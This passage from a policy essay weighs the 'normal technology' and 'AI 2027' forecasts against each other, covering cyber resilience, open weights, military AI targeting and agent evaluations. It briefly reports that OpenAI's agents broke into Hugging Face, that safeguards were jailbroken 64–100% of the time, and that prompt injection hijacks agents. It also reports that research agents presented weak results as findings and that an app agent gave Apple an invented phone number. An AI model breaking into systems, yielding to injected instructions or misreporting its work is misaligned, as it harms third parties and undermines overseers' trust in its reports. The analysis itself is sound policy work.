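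Recovery is also slower in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. Bug-finding tools, where defenders suffered some early damage and then gained the advantage, are therefore a weaker precedent here.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a strategy of resilience, an idea they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system can change after a shock but must keep its core functions. A hospital that loses its computers for a day is resilient if it can treat patients using paper records and restore its data by the evening.

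Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with dangers in advance, while liability makes someone pay for harm afterwards. Resilience also deals with harm after it occurs, but requires preparation, such as the hospital's backups. The Knight Institute essay calls for resilience to sudden shocks as well, such as the theft of a powerful model, so that a shock need not lead to harm.

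The essay sorts resilience measures into four groups:

| Aim | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency from developers | Still useful |
| Defend against particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, incentives for software makers to use AI in defence | Still useful |
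| Spread access and control | Open model releases, AI for all defenders, several competing regulators | Could make AI harder to control |

Most of the disagreement is about the last group. Open models let more people find flaws, but they also increase the number of developers who could lose control of a system, and competing regulators make it harder to stop all of those developers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

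That is sensible advice for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but it doesn't work for open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A government that discovered a danger afterwards could only restrict future releases.

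### The case for nonproliferation

To limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, a government might require a licence to build or distribute the most capable models, restrict exports of the chips used to train them, or ban open-weight releases above some level of capability.

A strong argument for such limits is that a government cannot undo the mistake of allowing a dangerous release, whereas delaying a harmless one by six months deprives people of six months of benefits. Limits also leave models with companies that can watch for misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's newer model between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards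 did little to impede its tests of recent open models.

Even Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight Institute essay, grant that nonproliferation, or limiting who can build advanced AI, might be necessary against a superintelligence, since governments can monitor a handful of developers more easily than hundreds. They object mainly that the limits would not hold. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, many developers know how to build capable models, and training them keeps getting cheaper. Governments would have to restrict more and more to keep control. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict where AI researchers can travel.

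The essay also warns that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If thousands of products relied on the same few AI models, one flaw could expose them all. But any concentrated market carries this risk, and AI could become concentrated even without licences because the best models are so expensive to train.

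### How much time restriction buys

As long as some capable developer keeps releasing weights, keeping other models closed can delay a danger only until open models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. AISI had earlier put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

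The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to pass. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

These figures can also overstate how long a restriction would have lasted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days because another 29 days passed. Similarly, six to seven months before October is around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But defenders who had Mythos had only about five months from the announcement before Z.ai released the weights of its comparable GLM-5.3, which attackers could then download.

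A ban on open weights in one country might not delay attackers at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report in favour of open models, says that Washington considered a ban this summer and decided against it. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. If the ban had applied only to American companies, attackers could still have downloaded the better Chinese model.

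Chip controls can restrict Chinese developers, but their effect is hard to measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Despite this sevenfold US advantage, a Chinese company has come within about three months of the frontier. The gap might have been shorter without the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the controls a modest and legitimate way to protect a national lead, but a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

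A head start of a few months can still help defenders. Suppose developers with early access to a model publish fixes for 1,000 flaws on the first day, and a hospital installs 10% of its outstanding fixes each month. When attackers get a similar model five months later, 590 of the flaws are still open. Doubling the delay to ten months would reduce the number of open flaws to 349. If the hospital instead installed 40% of its outstanding fixes each month, only 78 would remain after five months.

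The hospital would therefore gain more from better maintenance than from another five months of restriction. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that, if restriction gains only a few months, the urgent task is to invest in resilience. But the hospital's case also supports some restriction, because without any delay all 1,000 flaws would still be open when attackers came.

Defenders may also keep a lead after open models catch up with an earlier closed one. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research in which the length of hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. Someone defending with the best closed model was therefore about one doubling ahead of an attacker with the best open one. This lead helps a bank that keeps improving its security, but a school that leaves its network unchanged becomes vulnerable once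 open models are good enough to break into it, even if closed models are much better by then.

### Staged access

Staged access combines nonproliferation with resilience by giving a model to defenders first. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The purpose of the restriction was to build resilience before similar models became widely available.

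Anthropic made the arrangement more lasting in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it said are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI also requires organisations to register for its models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

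Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would try a much shorter delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. At the rate in the example, the hospital would install about 5% of its outstanding fixes in that time. A short delay can help the few companies that write the most widely used software, but it does almost nothing for the organisations that have to install their fixes.

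Staged access also requires an AI company to decide who counts as a defender. Large software firms are easy to recognise and have security teams that can use the model, but a rural hospital may qualify and have nobody who can use it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme important but insufficient, and want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get AI-assisted security testing too. They also accept that good government testing before a model's release could give defenders more time to prepare.

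### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had concluded that AI's dangers call for "extraordinary" regulation without defining the word. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of expected harm rather than harm that has already occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools criminals misuse.
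- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of the three marks a policy has, the stronger they think its justification should be. An emergency order banning open models before any disaster would have all three. If a legislature passed the same ban after ordinary debate, it would have only the first two.

Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals also have the first two marks. Compulsory screening of synthetic biology orders would burden honest laboratories to prevent an attack that has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan can defend screening on the grounds that it would interfere with far fewer legitimate activities than a limit on general-purpose AI would. That is a good argument, but the three marks do not measure how much a restriction interferes with legitimate activities.

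They also cite earlier attempts to control information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent shows how much harm a broad restriction can do. It is a weaker guide to the danger of AI, because an AI agent can plan and carry out a crime, while encryption can only help hide one.

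Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have made the American government bad at all three. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can sometimes do it alone, and more satisfying because the burden falls on those who create the risk. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and protection for safety researchers.

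They predict that governments will take extraordinary measures unless those governments invest heavily in resilience. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep the abilities behind such attacks from malicious users. A warning costs a government very little, but many of the schools, hospitals and local agencies that most need to act on it depend on public money for the staff who would do the work.

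## Competition, military pressure and the pace of institutions

Much of the caution that slows AI's spread is voluntary, and organizations that exercise it can lose ground to competitors. The Knight Institute essay defines an AI arms race as a contest in which companies, governments or armies deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, and careful ones lose to reckless ones. Such a race would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly and their confidence that people will stay in control.

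### Who pays for an accident

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have often raced to cut safety and that governments know how to stop such races. American steamboat owners, meatpackers, mine operators and clothing manufacturers all cut safety in this way in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. Most of the harm fell on passengers, customers and workers, who could not easily judge the danger. The races ended once inspections, safety standards and liability made the companies bear the cost.

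Suppose a company gains $6 million by skipping a safety test and reaching the market early, and the resulting accidents cost $10 million on average. If the company pays for 40% of the damage, skipping the test earns it $2 million. If it pays for all of the damage, it loses $4 million, so a regulator can remove the incentive to skip the test while still letting companies compete. But if the first company to market gains $30 million, skipping the test is profitable even for a company that pays for all of the damage. In the historical cases, governments made companies pay for more of the damage. Those cases are weaker evidence that this would work when the prize is as large as in *AI 2027*, where companies and countries think the winner may control the future.

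The earlier races also took a long time to end. Commercial steamboats began running in America in 1807, Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838, and deaths fell only after it passed a stricter one in 1852.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to countries. If a government lets its hospitals or power companies adopt unsafe AI, the accidents will mostly hurt its own people, so it has little reason to race. They therefore compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power plants, and public backlash driven by fear of accidents held nuclear power back in many countries. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw a lot of talk about beating China to better models but no "rush to adopt AI haphazardly".

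They explicitly leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own.

### From contracts to targets

Three months after the essay appeared, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The AI Futures Project put the contracts' combined value at $800 million and noted that such contracts did not appear in its scenario until late 2026.

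In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the whole department to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he may have meant alignment between offices rather than AI alignment. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed, which gives commanders a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

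The military, too, has adopted AI widely but often shallowly. Staff quickly took up the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July out of about three million military and civilian personnel (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). But their access was limited. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect AI to an inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

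Militaries have adopted AI much more extensively for choosing targets. The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an exercise in which about 20 people using it matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Adoption started slowly here too, as the project began in 2017 and only became a permanent budget programme in 2026. But its maker, Palantir, says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years.

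In its war against Iran, the United States used Maven, which had Claude built in. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision to strike, DefenseScoop reported.

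The value of that decision depends on how much time people have to make it. If 20 officers working 12-hour shifts reviewed 100 targets in a day, each target could get almost two and a half hours of an officer's time. With 1,000 targets, each would get about 14 minutes. This exaggerates the pressure on the first day of a war, because officers can study many targets beforehand, but that preparation helps less with targets the system finds during the fighting.

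On 28 February an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare considers AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Even so, faster targeting leaves people less time to notice that a map is out of date.

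### What the omission costs

The Minab strike shows why the comparison with nuclear power does not extend to war. The United States gained the military advantage of speed, while the victims were Iranians. The United States was therefore like the company in the earlier example, which keeps the whole gain from skipping a test and pays for very little of the damage.

Leaving out military AI weakens the economic forecast only a little, since Central Command's use of Maven gives an insurer no reason to adopt AI faster. It weakens the argument about control more, because armies now buy general-purpose models from the companies that supply everyone else. Military demands can therefore influence what those companies are willing to build and which limits they can insist on.

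Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in early 2026 over military use of Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply AI to classified networks.

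Anthropic sued over two designations. In August a federal judge struck one down for violating the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. But by early September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, so a win would come too late to preserve Anthropic's position.

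The majority has a point, since few people would want software companies to set military policy. The dispute was also about which uses to allow, not whose model was safer. But a supplier that insisted on limits lost its customer to competitors, which is close to the essay's definition of an arms race.

### Racing to build and racing to use

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to deploy AI applications than about races to develop AI methods. Political leaders often talk as if the two were the same. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants objected that the American strategy assumes technological leadership automatically brings military advantage.

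Both countries are also racing to use AI. Hegseth's order made adoption rates and speed of deployment official measures of success. In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials who have to meet such targets may count unneeded chatbots toward them, although targets don't necessarily make adoption haphazard.

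Much less is known about the Chinese military. Reuters reported in October 2025 that its procurement notices had begun to mention models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The notices are evidence of what the military wants to buy, but not of what its units use in the field. This uncertainty encourages a race, because American planners who cannot see what China has deployed tend to prepare for the worst.

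A race to build models could be more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor first allowed, because here too the developer does not bear all the harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company, Hugging Face. Making developers pay for such damage would help, as it did with steamboats, unless they expected to gain more from winning than they would lose in fines.

### The pacing problem

Regulation can end a race only if the regulator acts in time. Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Part of the delay is useful, because legislators need evidence, affected people need a chance to object, and companies need time to comply. The Knight Institute essay treats the delay as a problem even if AI never spreads faster than it does now. It recommends resilience measures partly because many of them, such as incident reporting, don't require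 lawmakers to predict what will go wrong.

How long a legislature has to regulate AI depends on when the harm begins. A legislature that wants to regulate AI in hiring has roughly as long as employers take to adopt it, so slow diffusion gives lawmakers more time. If the danger is a model that escapes during development, they have only as long as a company takes to build that model.

Three American states have passed laws governing the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

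| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

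California's law took effect just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, even though the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. That is quick for a legislature, and much quicker than Congress was to regulate steamboats, but it looks slower compared with the pace of AI progress. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, about 18 months before the first audits could begin. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in the spring, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

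The states also acted despite pressure from Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that they would hold America back in its race with China. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois followed. So the rivalry has not stopped regulation, though it may have kept the laws modest.

These laws make companies disclose more without limiting what they may build. That is a sensible start, since both camps support transparency. But the reports will only help if somebody can act on them, and a state agency that learns of an incident within 72 hours still needs staff who understand it. Independent audits are an improvement, because METR found Anthropic's own risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, however, is $1 million, which Anthropic earned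 about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

International bodies have so far produced proposals rather than rules. On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue the compact while chairing the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

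A year would be very fast for a global agreement, and probably fast enough if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. But Eli Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, so on their forecast the framework could arrive after the event it was meant to govern. An agreement also needs the countries that lead in AI to join. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies endorsed the Paris Call, a looser declaration on AI safety, on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

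Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. Waiting makes sense for limits that would only push developers abroad if Britain imposed them alone. But there is little reason to delay incident reporting, which California introduced by itself.

### Acting fast and acting well

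Smaller institutions can change their rules much faster. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

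The cap may have worked better than that suggests. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge, and the cap cannot stop many people from submitting two thin papers each. But arXiv called it a stopgap and can change it at any time, so it is reasonable to act on incomplete evidence.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to improve the quality of submissions as well as limit their number. For 2027 it limits authors to five submissions, makes submissions public under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as usual. The video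 rule nevertheless seems well designed, because it tests whether an author understands the paper, and AI has made such understanding scarcer.

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, only about five weeks after its release, but lifted the block that May. In September 2026 the city announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

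The evidence on AI in schools is still limited. Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A temporary ban for young children is defensible on that evidence, but a ban on all uses would stop schools from finding out which ones help, unless they allow AI in some classrooms as a trial.

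### Faster institutions, or bypassed ones

AI might shorten the delay by helping institutions do their work. Pentagon officials have used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The department is also testing AI for deciding which information to classify (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Maven includes a tool to speed up the slow process of approving intelligence for allies.

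These uses save time where paperwork causes the delay. But even if AI wrote a safety rule instantly, people would still have to consult on it, negotiate it and defend it in court, just as instant coding would not shorten the rest of the 30-day software project. AI can help officials read 10,000 public comments overnight, but it also adds to their reading by helping lobbyists send 100,000. Journals and conferences already have this problem, since AI helps authors write papers as well as helping reviewers read them.

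The Pentagon plans to gain much of its new speed by removing checks. Hegseth treats barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Removing either a pointless form or a useful test makes an institution faster, but removing the test also has a downside that the institution may not discover until something fails.

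The other reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people will bypass slow institutions, as doctors did when they consulted chatbots without waiting for their hospitals. Whether people can do this depends on what the institution controls. A school can ban chatbots in class, but it can't stop a student from using one to write an essay at home. But an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, and an official who prefers Claude can't install it on a classified network.

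Slow institutions therefore still do much to slow the spread of AI where people need a licence, a secure network or a court's judgment, but do little where people need only information. Their effect also depends on who can waive their requirements. Hegseth's monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own requirements but not those set by Congress in law. Statutory safeguards take longer to create, but are much harder for a government to remove quickly.

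## What the two sides agreed in writing, and what would tell them apart

Both camps want governments to understand AI better before having to act on it. The AI Futures Project lists three debates between them from 2025. Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and Lifland debated Kapoor. According to dkalish, Lifland and Kapoor also agreed in their 6 May debate that there should be more openness about what models can do and that governments should be better prepared for shocks to employment. They disagreed about how long people would keep checking AI's work. Kapoor expected this to become a lasting part of many occupations, while Lifland expected AI systems to take it over fairly soon.

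In July CSET hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They looked for near-term questions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two groups together and drafted a joint essay, which they published on 12 November.

### The eleven points

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points of agreement. The first two cover what happens before and after strong AGI arrives. Until it arrives, both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology that industries adopt gradually. If strong AGI is developed and in use within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful, though it might survive if strong AGI takes longer to arrive. The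 *AI 2027* side adds in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which makes the dividing line less clear.

The two sides also agreed on three forecasts. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. It may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then. AI will matter at least as much as the internet did.

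The other six concern safety and policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits.
- Governments need their own experts to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
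- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two sides agree on the point about critical systems for very different reasons. The *AI 2027* writers think people might one day hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan told his ICML audience in July 2026 that a future in which AI owns and runs companies is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. Better alignment research could therefore end the agreement by removing the *AI 2027* writers' objection but not Narayanan's.

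### How the forecasts have fared

The benchmark forecast is on course. The joint essay said it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat experts on every capability benchmark in the launch reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The best score on it was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

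Harder tests are replacing the old ones. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes Senior SWE-bench, which grades software work on both correctness and taste. Four leading models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tied at 34.7%. This change doesn't much support either side, because both expected high scores on the old tests. But *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a high score means the underlying job is easy to automate.

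The essay was less accurate about autonomy. It predicted that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Two months later, hundreds of AI agents at the software company Cursor spent an uninterrupted week building a web browser. The browser had more than a million lines of code and could display simple websites, but it was far from ready for ordinary use.

AI produced mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, more than two years before early 2029. This plainly contradicts one expectation, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by then. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

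Both camps got this wrong. The *AI 2027* writers had agreed "only barely" with the forecasts for 2029, so fast progress fits their wider view. Narayanan and Kapoor can keep their economic forecast, because it never depended on slow invention. The proofs are a bigger problem for Narayanan's July hypothesis that language models are nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture three months later used a completely new construction. Narayanan can still reply that a computer can check a proof, while much creative work has no such test.

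The two sides no longer agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, gives it about 20%. This makes the dispute easier to settle, because the two sides now expect different things by early 2029.

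### What makes a result informative

A result helps someone choose between two views only if one view made it more likely than the other did. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the first view ÷ chance on the second)

Suppose a reader considers the two views equally likely. If benchmark saturation is 95% likely under the fast view and 90% likely under the slow view, seeing it happen raises the reader's confidence in the fast view from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the chance that AI will write a paper good enough for a leading conference by the end of 2027 is 50% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. Success would raise the reader's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 83%, and failure would lower it to 36%.

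These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the workshop's finding was awkward as well as encouraging. If the two camps expect much the same from the next few years, we can't tell who is right from most of the news in those years, and the useful results are those that would surprise one side but not the other.

### Personal assistants as a test

Cotra and Narayanan identified one such result in April 2025. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026, one that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be "a big shift" and would "significantly change my evaluation", though he did not promise to abandon his view. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such assistants within a week. Developers then ran into unreliability,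 high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack an agent. If developers overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

Two products now come close to what Cotra described. Meta launched Muse in September 2026. *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’* (Heer, 2026) reports that users connect their email, bank accounts and other services, and that Muse fills in forms, makes reservations and pays bills. OpenAI announced its Dots agents later that month. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

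Many people evidently want to use the new assistants. *Here be dragons* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that within two months of Muse's launch, more than 10 million Americans had signed up and a quarter of them were using it on any given day. But Siegler (2026), who mostly likes the assistants, finds in *Profoundly Proactive* that most people have no idea what to do with them. Heer's own to-do list included watering plants, cleaning and house repairs, and software could do very little of it.

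There is much less evidence on reliability. Muse's popularity does not show that it can work unsupervised, because it asks users to confirm purchases, but needing confirmation does not mean it is bad at the job. Loosemore reports that the average purchase is $200. If a check takes a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents, and a wrong purchase wastes the whole $200, checking is worthwhile when more than one purchase in 400 goes wrong, so even an assistant that was right 99% of the time would still need supervision.

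Cost is another barrier. Loosemore reports that Meta will not fully expand Muse until it is ten times as cost-efficient. This matters less by Narayanan's own standard, because he said in the same conversation that a reliable agent would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He did not expect high costs to last. Access may be harder to fix, because a retailer can keep out even a perfect assistant, and Heer notes that shopping on Amazon through Muse breaks Amazon's terms of service.

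Muse and Dots therefore pass the generality part of the test, and at least Muse passes the demand part. No one has shown that either passes the dependability part. An independent tester would have to measure how often they finish ordinary tasks correctly without human intervention. Even a clear pass would apply only to errands, where most mistakes do little harm.

The same products are also evidence against one of Cotra's fears. She worried that AI companies would put nearly all their effort into speeding up research and not bother to build a great assistant, because that would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. The public would then have little warning. Meta is spending heavily to put an unfinished assistant in front of millions of people, which gives the public some practice with agents.

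### The promised metrics

The joint essay ended by saying that its writers were working together on metrics that would show which future was arriving, but they do not appear to have published any. The closest substitute is CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks in real settings. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The paper's 17 authors have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*.

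In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to publish an iPhone app. It built a simple breathing app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything within 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app. An agent a hundred times as fast would have got it into the store less than an hour sooner, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. The agent also lost track of its login details and gave Apple an invented phone number. Apple's reviewers approved the app anyway, which suggests that slow reviews aren't always careful.

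In a later experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a question central to the dispute. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agent's work.

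The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of their model credits unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A different model had nearly all the same problems when it tried one of the questions.

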